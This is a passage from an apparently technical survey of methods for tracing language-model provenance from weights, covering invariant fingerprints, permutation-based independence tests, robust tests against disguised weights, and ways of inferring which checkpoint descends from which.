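CodeLlama's low score reflects its long further training on code, but it is still hundreds of times higher than any independent model's. Four of the independent models have slightly negative scores, which is odd for a method that chooses the best matching of 32 blocks. Thakur and Khoury may therefore have compared the blocks in their original order here.

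### What seven unrelated models can establish

The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 looks decisive, but the formal evidence is weak. If k of the n unrelated models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

For CodeLlama, k is 0 and n is 7, so p = 1/8 = 0.125. If CodeLlama were also unrelated, each of the eight models would have a 1 in 8 chance of getting the top score. The formula uses only the ranking, so a score of 0.999 would give the same p-value. With n unrelated models, the p-value can't be below 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 of them and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

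Adding derivatives of the same root does not increase the effective sample size, because they are not independent of each other. In a larger test on small networks, Thakur and Khoury had 84 unrelated pairs but only three roots, so they count the effective sample as three. They also warn that a rare architecture may have too few independently trained models for a formal test.

This matters most when an investigator searches a library of bases. With seven unrelated models for each base, the formal guarantee allows one false match in eight comparisons, or 25 in a library of 200 bases. The real number would probably be far lower because the unrelated scores are so close to zero. Showing that requires either an assumption about how unrelated scores are distributed or a different test, such as a permutation test, which gives exact p-values without other models.

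### Products of attention matrices

The same cancellation works in attention. In *HuRef*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), the starting point is the formula for a single attention head,

softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V W_O

where X holds the inputs and softmax turns scores into proportions. The query and key matrices appear only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only as W_V W_O. Replacing W_Q with W_Q C and W_Kᵀ with C⁻¹W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix C, therefore changes both matrices but not their product.

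Products inside a block still depend on the order of the positions in the residual stream. Reordering those positions throughout the model turns W_Q W_Kᵀ into Pᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ P. It also changes the embedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, from E to EP. HuRef cancels this by putting embeddings on both sides:

E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ,  E W_V W_O Eᵀ,  E W₁ W₂ Eᵀ

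In the third product, W₁ and W₂ are the two feed-forward matrices. The rows and columns of these products correspond to tokens, whose identity doesn't depend on how the model arranges its internal positions. HuRef compares two models by the cosine similarity of these products.

Zeng and colleagues also wanted to let developers publish a fingerprint without revealing any weights. They trained a network to turn the products into pictures of dogs, with related models producing similar dogs. They also added a cryptographic proof that the developer had generated the picture honestly. In a study, 72 participants matched models correctly from the pictures 94.74% of the time. The image generator sometimes produces similar dogs for dissimilar models, so the numerical comparison is better evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that HuRef cannot compare models with different numbers of layers.

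*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two attention products but keeps only their singular values. Its method, GhostSpec, discards the smallest values, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, and measures the mean squared difference d between two layers' values. For models of different depths, it matches the layers in order, with a penalty for each one skipped. The final score is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−k(d − τ))), where the constant k sets how steeply the score falls as d increases, and the constant τ is the value of d at which the score is 0.5.

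Reordering or rotating the positions in the residual stream doesn't change the singular values, so GhostSpec doesn't need the embeddings. Reordered and rescaled copies of Llama-2-7B both scored 0.976, the highest value in the test. Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a heavily pruned derivative, scored 0.889, although its matrices are too small for a direct comparison with the original.

GhostSpec achieved an F1 score of 0.987 across 55 pairs, and a simpler version that correlates layer averages reached 0.973. F1 combines the share of related pairs found with the share of matches that are correct. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same 55 pairs.

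Because GhostSpec discards the directions, its scores have some of the same ambiguity as layer statistics. The unrelated OPT-6.7B scored 0.50 against Llama-2-7B, and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78 against Llama-2-13B. This ambiguity matters in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, which Yoon and colleagues had linked to Qwen2.5-14B by comparing standard deviations. That pair scored 0.93 on GhostSpec, higher than the 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B and its known derivative Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Their caution is reasonable, since both methods measure the overall shape of the weights and could be wrong for the same reason.

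### Matching the positions before comparing

An alternative to cancelling the order of the residual positions is to work it out. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, do this with the embeddings. They take the tokens that both vocabularies contain, calculate the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other, and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best matching. The sign of each matched similarity shows whether that column has been flipped. After putting the first model's query and key matrices in the second model's order, they score each layer by centred kernel alignment (CKA) and average the results:

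AWM(A, B) = (1/2L) Σ (|CKA_Q| + |CKA_K|)

CKA compares two matrices through their Gram matrices, which hold the inner products between all pairs of rows. Let K and G be the two Gram matrices after centring. CKA multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the value that would result if K and G were proportional:

CKA = ⟨K, G⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖G‖)

Rotating all the rows together leaves their inner products unchanged, so AWM never has to work out how an attention head arranges its internal dimensions. (Other methods apply CKA to a running model's activations instead.)

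Plain CKA is badly biased when the matrices have many columns. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a score of 0.976 for unrelated data with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. Long random rows are nearly at right angles, so both Gram matrices resemble the identity and therefore each other. For two matrices of independent random numbers, each with n rows and d columns, the expected score is about d/(d + n), which gives 0.976 here and 0.5 for square matrices. AWM uses a corrected estimate that averages zero for unrelated data.

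Zeng and colleagues prove that rotation and multiplication by a constant don't change CKA. They also prove that a common type of normalization layer allows residual positions to be reordered, flipped in sign or rescaled together, all of which AWM's matching step can undo. On 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, AWM had an AUROC of 1.000 and HuRef had 0.957. The related pairs included models further trained on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. Even with no errors on 90 unrelated pairs, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit if the pairs were independent).

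In Chen and colleagues' comparison, AWM did not distinguish same-series pairs from independent pairs. This is not a fault in a test of ancestry, because most same-series pairs have no weights in common and should also score near zero.

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, also start with the embeddings, but aim for a p-value without a pool of unrelated models. If E and E′ are the embeddings of the shared tokens, their method works in three steps:

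1. Compute E′ᵀE and split it into a rotation U and a stretch. U is the rotation that best aligns the two models.
2. Find the reordering P closest to U, and let c = tr(PUᵀ). The maximum is n, the width of the model.
3. Bound the p-value by p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

For unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein assume that every rotation U is equally likely. The trace of a random rotation is rarely more than a few units from zero, and its chance of exceeding c falls roughly as exp(−c²/2). The bound multiplies this by n! because the method picks the best of n! reorderings. For a model of width 896, ln(896!) is about 5,199, so c must exceed 102 for the bound to fall below 1. A trace of 325.9 gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

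That last figure comes from an experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhang and Goldstein deleted the model's embeddings, replaced its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and trained it further with new embeddings that started at zero. After 1.64 billion tokens, the trace was 94.5, too low to count. After 4.82 billion tokens, the method matched all 896 positions correctly. The remaining layers were still set up for inputs in the old arrangement, so training rebuilt the embeddings to fit.

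Another experiment used four models trained from two random seeds on two datasets. The method linked only models that shared a seed, regardless of their training data, which supports the claim that it detects shared starting weights. It also recovered how SOLAR-10.7B was built. Its developers stacked the first 24 and last 24 layers of Mistral-7B.

The tiny p-values depend on the assumption about random rotations. Zhang and Goldstein prove that assumption when one embedding matrix consists of independent random numbers, as it does before training. It may not hold for two trained models, because they could share some structure and the popular AdamW optimizer does not treat all rotations alike. The separation Zhang and Goldstein observed on the benchmark LeaFBench is more persuasive than the tiny p-values, since any cut-off between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave the same classifications.

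The five methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it compares | Changes it survives by proof or construction | Changes it survived in tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Entries of W_out W_in without the identity part | Reordering and reciprocal rescaling of hidden units | Fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning, quantization | AUROC 1.0 on 52 and 45 pairs |
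| HuRef (Zeng and colleagues) | E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ and two similar products | Reordering of hidden units and residual positions; invertible changes inside attention | Fine-tuning, some further pretraining | AUROC 0.957 on AWM's 150 pairs, 0.994 on LeaFBench |
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | CKA of query and key matrices after matching positions | Rotation inside attention; reordering, sign flips and common scaling of residual positions | Long further training, pruning, conversion to a mixture of experts | AUROC 1.000 on 150 pairs |
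| GhostSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O | Changes that cancel in the products; rotation of residual positions | Pruning, merging, added layers | F1 0.987 on 55 pairs |
| Matrix-driven homology (Zhang and Goldstein) | Best rotation between embeddings | Reordering combined with scaling | New tokenizer, pruning, stacked layers | AUROC 1.000 on LeaFBench |

The results in the last column come from different sets of pairs, so small differences between them mean little. LeaFBench seems to be the easier test, since HuRef did better on it than on AWM's pairs. Yoon and colleagues' standard-deviation score also reached 0.995 there, even though it gave many unrelated models high scores in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Detecting a deliberately disguised model is harder than any of these benchmarks. The few tests of disguise suggest that lowering a score on purpose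 reduces the model's performance, though sometimes only a little.

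## Testing whether two models were trained independently

A similarity score is only useful as evidence if the investigator knows how high unrelated models can score. Thakur and Khoury checked this by scoring other models, but they had only seven, so the p-value for CodeLlama couldn't fall below 0.125. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for other models by shuffling the hidden units of one of the two models and comparing the real pair's score with the scores of the shuffled versions.

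The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the finished weights, this implies θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, meaning that neither carries any information about the other. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, and treat the data and all other training choices as fixed. Two models trained on the same data from different random weights are therefore independent, and so are a teacher and a distilled student that began from fresh weights. Two models that began from the same random weights are dependent, even if they were trained on completely different data. The test can therefore help identify a model's base but not its fine-tuning data.

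A model's random starting weights still affect its behaviour after training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of the inputs, and a copy with a different random seed favoured a different token. These preferences persisted through training well enough for Li and colleagues to distinguish models that differed only in their seed. Their method requires running the models, whereas the simplest tests by Zhu and colleagues need only the weights.

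### Why shuffled copies are a fair comparison

Before training, a layer's hidden units are interchangeable. The developer draws every unit's weights from the same distribution, so any order of the units is equally likely. Standard training also treats the units alike. If somebody had swapped units 1 and 2 before training, the same data would have produced the same finished model with units 1 and 2 swapped. For a training procedure A, starting weights θ⁰ and a reordering π,

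π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

The finished model and all its shuffled copies were therefore equally likely results of training. Statisticians call such outcomes exchangeable.

The order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary, and a derivative inherits it from its base. An unrelated model's order should match the base's no better than a random order would.

The permutation test uses this difference:

1. Measure how similar the two models are, for example by the straight-line distance between their weights, with a smaller distance giving a higher score.
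2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units without changing what the model computes, and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are T shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that are more similar to the second model than the original is, breaking ties at random. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1) / (T + 1), which is Thakur and Khoury's formula with shuffled copies in place of unrelated models.

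Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles, which makes 100 versions of the first model including the original. If the two models are independent, the original is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so even the strongest possible result, ranking first, has a p-value of 1/100. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, each followed by a comparison of billions of weights.

Of the 99 shuffled copies of Llama-2-7B, 25 were closer to the independently trained OpenLLaMA-7B than the original was, which gives a p-value of 0.26. No shuffled copy was closer than the original to Vicuna-7B v1.5, a derivative of Llama-2-7B, which gives a p-value of 0.01.

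Earlier research found raw distance unreliable because some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the permutation test corrects for this by putting the distances on a common scale. A derivative whose weights have grown during long training is far from its base, but even further from the shuffled copies.

### Matching the units layer by layer

A faster version of the test finds the best matching between the two models' hidden units and checks whether that matching follows the units' original order. It has three steps.

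First, calculate the cosine similarity between every hidden unit in one model and every hidden unit in the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Suppose a layer of Alder has four hidden units with input weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The same layer of a suspect model has (4, 3), (−3, 4), (3, −4) and (−4, −3). The cosine similarities are:

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 |
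|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Alder 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Alder 3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Alder 4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the best matching, Alder's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with the suspect's units 1, 2, 4 and 3 respectively, for a total of 3.2.

Second, compare this order with 1, 2, 3, 4 by Spearman correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between the two orders at position i, and h is the number of hidden units,

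r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

The differences are 0, 0, −1 and 1, so r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the 24 possible orders of four units, only the original order and the three that swap two neighbours give an r of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. With thousands of units, there are too many orders to list, so Zhu and colleagues convert r to a p-value with a standard formula based on the t-distribution. The formula gives 0.10 here, a poor approximation, but it is much more accurate for large layers.

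The p-value can now be extremely small without any shuffling. A feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, and the chance that a random matching puts them all in the original order is about 10⁻³⁹⁷¹³.

Third, combine the layers' p-values by Fisher's method. For L layers, the combined statistic is

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If the models are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Fisher's method requires the layers' p-values to be independent of each other. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds when the models are independent, because each layer's hidden units can be shuffled without affecting the other layers.

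Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of this test. The first uses only the weights. It matches the rows of each layer's up-projection matrix, one of the two matrices that a feed-forward layer applies to its input. The second runs both models on random tokens and matches their hidden units by their activations.

### Results for models with known histories

The main experiment covered 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, consisting of six separately trained base models and their derivatives. These form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Both matching tests gave every related pair a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. The p-values for the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Some of the results for Llama-2-7B were:

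| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Relation | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (first version) | independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | derivative | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | derivative | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
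| Llemma-7B | derivative | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The first Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B are a useful check for false matches because their spectral signatures are very similar, but none of the three independence tests linked them. Comparing outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first Llama's or Amber's did, even though only CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2.

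Llemma, a mathematics model built on CodeLlama, is the hardest derivative in the table to trace. Its training after Llama 2 used another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training. Its link to Llama 2 was still far stronger than the test needed to detect it.

These tiny p-values matter when an investigator searches a large library. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, comparing one checkpoint with 200 unrelated bases would produce 0.00000002 false matches on average, and the test would still detect all 69 related pairs. This cut-off relies on the t-distribution formula being accurate for very rare matches, but the results leave a wide margin for error.

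Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a model that appeared anonymously on Hugging Face in early 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, said that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized copy of an old Mistral model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that this model was based on Llama 2. The weight-matching result was consistent with this, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Miqu and Llama-2-70B. Two other models of the same architecture, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. Mensch had already confirmed the leak, so this was a check against a known answer.

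To test for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training data. The p-value from matched weights was 0.819 after 18 billion tokens and between 0.64 and 0.79 at the three earlier checkpoints, so the shared data and recipe didn't cause a false alarm.

### A version that survives shuffling

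If ClinicChat's uploader shuffles the hidden units after fine-tuning, the units no longer follow Alder's order, and the tests above can't detect the relationship. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by disguising the weights of a copy of Llama-2-7B without changing its outputs. The weight-matching test gave a p-value of 0.517 for the copy and the original.

Their robust test uses the structure of the feed-forward layers in most current language models. Each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, one in the gate matrix G and one in the up-projection matrix U. A third matrix, D, writes the result back:

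f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Anyone who moves a unit's row in G has to move its row in U to the same position, or the layer will multiply the wrong numbers together.

The robust test runs both models on the same text and matches their hidden units twice, once by the gate activations Gx and once by the up-projection activations Ux. It then correlates the two matchings with each other instead of with the original order. Suppose the uploader rearranged four units so that Alder's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match ClinicChat's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. The Spearman correlation between this order and the original is 0, so the earlier test finds no sign that the models are related. But the gate and up-projection matchings are both 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation in the robust test is 1.

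The robust test gave all 69 related pairs a value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. It also detected copies of Llama 2 and two of its derivatives that Zhu and colleagues had disguised by rotating the residual positions and adjusting the normalization layers to compensate. This disguise defeated HuRef, an invariant fingerprint. Its three scores for Vicuna and Llama 2 fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.09 and 0.16, while unrelated models scored up to 0.13.

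Unlike the earlier tests, the robust test is not guaranteed to produce true p-values. Two independent models could both learn a unit that responds to, say, closing brackets. If those units matched in both the gate and up-projection activations, the two matchings would agree slightly even without shared ancestry. The observed effect seems small, since the values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. However, the 21 models come from only six base models, so the 141 pairs represent just 15 pairs of separately trained bases.

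The OLMo experiment is a more direct check. The robust test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at the four checkpoints. The last value is low, but the four tests produced 16 p-values in total, and at least one of 16 independent p-values would be this low by chance about 35% of the time. A longer run would help rule out a trend, because 18 billion tokens is very little training for a modern language model.

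The robust test also works on layers that didn't inherit their weights. Zhu and colleagues replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward layers in turn with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide. They trained each new layer to imitate the old one's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama 2. For 31 of the layers, the values were between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The other layer imitated its original poorly, but its value was still about 10⁻²⁶.

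Zhu and colleagues present this as evidence that the test still works when someone tries hard to hide a model's origin. But the new layers contain no inherited weights, so the test can also detect close imitation of a single layer. Ordinary distillation gives the student much less information about each of the teacher's layers, because the student is usually trained only on the teacher's final outputs.

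The same technique extends the test to models without gate matrices. Zhu and colleagues trained a gated layer to imitate the first feed-forward layer of each model, then compared the two gated layers. The test gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tuned versions, and 0.359 for GPT-2 and OpenAI's separately trained first GPT.

### Finding the layers that two models share

The robust test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if the layers have different widths. Zhu and colleagues used it to study the two small Llama 3.2 language models, which Meta made by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each of the 8B model's 32 feed-forward layers with each of the 3B model's 28, and counted a pair as a match if the test gave a value below 0.0001. If these values behave like p-values, 896 comparisons of unrelated layers would produce about 0.09 false matches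 on average.

Every layer of the 3B model matched exactly one layer of the 8B model, in the same order. The 8B model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no counterpart, so Meta appears to have removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11. Meta also reduced the number of hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first layer, the remaining units came from all parts of the original layer, so Meta did not simply keep the first 8,192.

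The results for the 16-layer 1B model were less complete. Its first six layers matched the first six of the 8B model, and its next five matched layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. Its last two matched layers 31 and 32. Layers 12, 13 and 14 had no match, although the regular spacing suggests that they came from layers 24, 27 and 30. Heavier pruning may have left too little of those layers for the test to detect a match.

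Zhang and Goldstein also linked both small models to Llama-3.1-8B with their embedding-based method, which doesn't run the models.

Some models inherit only some of their matrices from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, combines parts of Mistral-7B with new components. Zhu and colleagues applied the weight-matching test to individual matrices in the first layer and found p-values of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrices and 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrices. They found no evidence that the gate and up-projection matrices came from Mistral (p = 0.517 and 0.716). A single score for the whole model would not have shown this difference between matrices.

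### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee for the earlier tests holds only if one of the two models was initialized and trained without regard to the order of its hidden units. This is a fairly weak assumption. The common optimizers SGD and Adam satisfy it because they apply the same update rule to every unit. A training procedure that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate it.

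Dropout, which switches off some of the hidden units at each training step, usually at random, is a more realistic problem. Once the developer fixes which units to switch off at each step, the units are no longer interchangeable. Unit 5 may miss the first step while unit 6 does not, so swapping their starting weights would not simply swap the finished units. Zhu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if dropout is random and treats all units alike on average, because the shuffled copies are then still as likely as the original. If two developers used the same random sequence for dropout, their models could in principle be slightly dependent despite different starting weights, but developers rarely use dropout for language models now.

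The test requires no assumptions about the other model, so Alder's developer can trust a low p-value without trusting ClinicChat's uploader. A high p-value is much weaker evidence, since the uploader may have shuffled the units.

If the weights aren't available, a developer may be able to test for independence using the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests that do this. They require a record of the order in which the original model saw its training examples, though part of the record may be enough, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. They also require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several language models.

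### What a low p-value leaves open

A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ means that such a close match would almost never occur between independent models. It does not measure how much one model inherited from the other or show that anyone copied improperly. Two laboratories that used the same architecture, software and random seed could accidentally start with identical weights. The test would correctly find their models dependent, even though neither had used the other's work.

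Dependence also doesn't prove a licence breach. Meta published Llama 2 for others to build on, so the link between Miqu and Llama 2 shows only that Mistral used Llama 2. Whether Mistral complied depends on the licence's terms and on how it used and distributed the model. Intent is even harder to establish, because an uploader who names the wrong base model may be hiding the real one or repeating someone else's mistake.

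The test also cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If ClinicChat and the coding model both descend from Alder, comparing them with each other could give a p-value as small as comparing either one with Alder. *Witness Overlap* (2026) notes that most other scores for pairs of models also do not show which model descends from the other.

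## Working out which checkpoint came first

An independence test can link ClinicChat to Birch, but it can't show which is the copy. Most scores for pairs of models are symmetric, meaning that S(A, B) = S(B, A). If a rule based only on such a score picks the first model as the parent, it will still pick the first when the two are swapped. On pairs in random order, the rule is therefore right only half the time, however well the score detects relatedness.

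Some edits leave marks that show which checkpoint came first. Pruning and quantization destroy information, so if half of B's weights are exactly zero and A's are not, B is almost certainly the later model. *Stemma*, a small research prototype, checks for such marks. On a set of 20 checkpoints, it gave the right direction for all seven pairs linked by quantization, pruning or an enlarged vocabulary. It gave no direction for the three pairs linked by ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or continued pretraining. Those are the common cases, and ordering them requires either a property that drifts in a known direction during training or a third model from the same family.

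### Family trees from distances and outliers

Model Tree Heritage Recovery (MoTHer), a method from Horwitz and colleagues, uses a property of the weights that drifts during training. It also uses distances between models' weights to identify which models are likely to be directly related. In a tree of 21 image models, the average distance between two models' corresponding layers correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-child links separating them. For LoRA derivatives, MoTHer instead computes the rank of the weight difference in each layer and uses the highest.

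For the direction of each link, MoTHer uses kurtosis, the measure of extreme weights, added up over the layers:

k(u) = Σₗ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight in layer l, μ is the layer's average weight, and E means the average over the layer. The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, 2 and six zeros have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4.

Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad training on large, general datasets and falls during narrow training on specialised ones. They tentatively suggest that a varied dataset needs a wider range of weights. Variance, skewness and entropy did not change as consistently. When they fine-tuned models at nine learning rates, kurtosis fell steadily except at the two highest rates, where training failed.

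The method has five steps:

1. Group the models into families by distance.
2. Within a family, record the distance Dᵢⱼ between each pair of models.
3. For each possible parent i and child j, set Kᵢⱼ = 1 if i has the lower kurtosis, and 0 otherwise. Set Tᵢⱼ = 1 for broad training and 0 for narrow training.
4. Compute the cost of each link as M = D + λ(K ⊕ T). The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when K and T differ, so λ is a penalty for a link that runs against the expected change in kurtosis. Horwitz and colleagues set λ to 0.3 times the average distance.
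5. Find the directed tree with the lowest total cost, known as the minimum directed spanning tree.

The last step uses the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm. For a given root, it picks the incoming link with the lowest score for every other model. If some of these links form a loop, it treats the loop as a single model, adjusts the scores and repeats.

Suppose the distances are 3 between Alder and Birch, 2 between Birch and ClinicChat, and 4 between Alder and ClinicChat. Alder, Birch and ClinicChat have kurtosis scores of 9, 7 and 6, and all the fine-tuning was narrow. The average entry in the distance table, counting the diagonal as zero, is 2, so λ = 0.6. The chain from Alder through Birch to ClinicChat totals 3 + 2 = 5. Making Birch the root reverses one link and raises the total to 5.6, and making ClinicChat the root reverses both and raises it to 6.2. Without the λ penalty, all three versions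 would total 5.

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on four sets of 105 image models. Each set had five trees, each with a public base model, four children and sixteen grandchildren. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right, and guessing would get about 5% of links right. MoTHer recovered every link for LoRA models of varying rank, 96% for LoRA models of a single rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, the paper lists 83% for the whole set but 90% for each of its five trees, which is inconsistent.

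Accuracy fell to 79% on a larger tree with 121 models and five levels. On another set of fully fine-tuned models, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

The only test on a published family used five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. MoTHer found three of the four links but placed version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. The later versions came from further broad training, so Horwitz and colleagues had to set T to 1 and reverse the kurtosis rule. The method's main weakness in a dispute is that someone has to state what kind of training produced each model, and the two sides may disagree about that.

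### Choosing among candidate parents

The problem is easier if the investigator already knows which model is the child and has a list of possible parents. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, approached it by estimating what each candidate's outputs would become if its weights moved to the child's:

f̄(x) = fₚ(x) + ∇fₚ(x) · (θ_c − θₚ)

The child's output on an input x can be estimated from a candidate parent as fₚ(x) + ∇fₚ(x) · (θ_c − θₚ), where fₚ(x) is the candidate's output, ∇fₚ(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights, and θ_c and θₚ are the child's and candidate's weights. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each weight. Because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, it should match the child's real output best when the candidate is the true parent.

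Suppose a model has one weight, w, and outputs w²x. The child has w = 3.1, and the candidates have w = 3 and w = −3. For x = 1, both candidates output 9 and the child outputs 9.61, so comparing outputs directly can't tell the candidates apart. The first-order estimate of the child's output is 9 + 6 · 0.1 = 9.6 from the first candidate and 9 − 6 · 6.1 = −27.6 from the second.

Yu and Wang tested this on ResNet-18 image models with seven possible parents. For models fine-tuned on the photo collection CIFAR-10, direct comparison found the right parent 90.2% of the time, and the estimate raised this to 94.6%. A neural network trained to recognise parent-child pairs from their weights and activations reached 99.9%. CKA found the parent less than half the time, even with the estimate. Yu and Wang suggest that CKA discards differences that a rotation could remove, which often help identify the parent.

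The trained detector also picked the right great-grandparent for 97.8% of models after three successive rounds of fine-tuning. In another test, Yu and Wang built a model from the layers of several others and fine-tuned it, and the detector identified the source of every layer. Its accuracy was only 37.6% on image-segmentation models. All of the candidate parents there were fine-tuned versions of one model, so they probably differed too little to tell apart.

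### The smaller-norm rule

Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, mixed parent and child models together and tried to identify which were related and which came first, without knowing in advance which were the children. Their simplest rule is that the parent has the smaller norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

The argument for the rule treats a very wide network as approximately linear in its weights. If training starts at θ₀ and has moved the weights by s(t) after time t, then

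‖θₜ‖² = ‖θ₀‖² + 2⟨θ₀, s(t)⟩ + ‖s(t)‖²

Yu and Wang prove that the last term grows throughout training. They drop the middle term, the inner product of the starting weights and the change, because random starting weights are small and average to zero.

That step is doubtful for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model with larger weights. If the parent's weights are (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes them by (0.3, −0.4), the norm falls from 5 to about 4.88. *Stemma* compared the norms of two base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions, using eight groups of weights for each. The norm rose in all eight groups for SmolLM2-135M and fell in all eight for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

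Yu and Wang's results vary by model family. The rule picked the parent in 95% to 97% of pairs for three versions of Stable Diffusion, 88.6% for Llama 2, and only 58.0% for Llama 3. They used a tenth of the models to decide which weights to measure, so the rule needed some models whose ancestry was already known.

To recover whole families, they combined the norm rule with clustering. The best version sometimes used the model with the smallest norm as a cluster's centre instead of the average. On 95 Llama models, it reached 97.7% in its best run but averaged 48.8% over ten runs. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting point, and an investigator without the right answers would not know which run to trust.

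A trained detector was more reliable. It compares the weights of two models position by position and predicts whether they are parent and child, and which is the parent. On pairs involving Llama 3, it detected every relationship and got the direction right 80% of the time. For Llama 2, it got the direction right 91.8% of the time.

However, the same few base models appeared in both training and testing, and only the children were new. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise Llama 3 itself, which would not help with an unfamiliar base. Yu and Wang also trained a detector on simple fully connected networks and tested it on other architectures. On CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy was 83.3% for convolutional networks, compared with 99.2% for a detector trained on convolutional networks. For vision transformers, its accuracy was 62.3%, below the 73.6% of the best clustering method.

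### A third checkpoint as a witness

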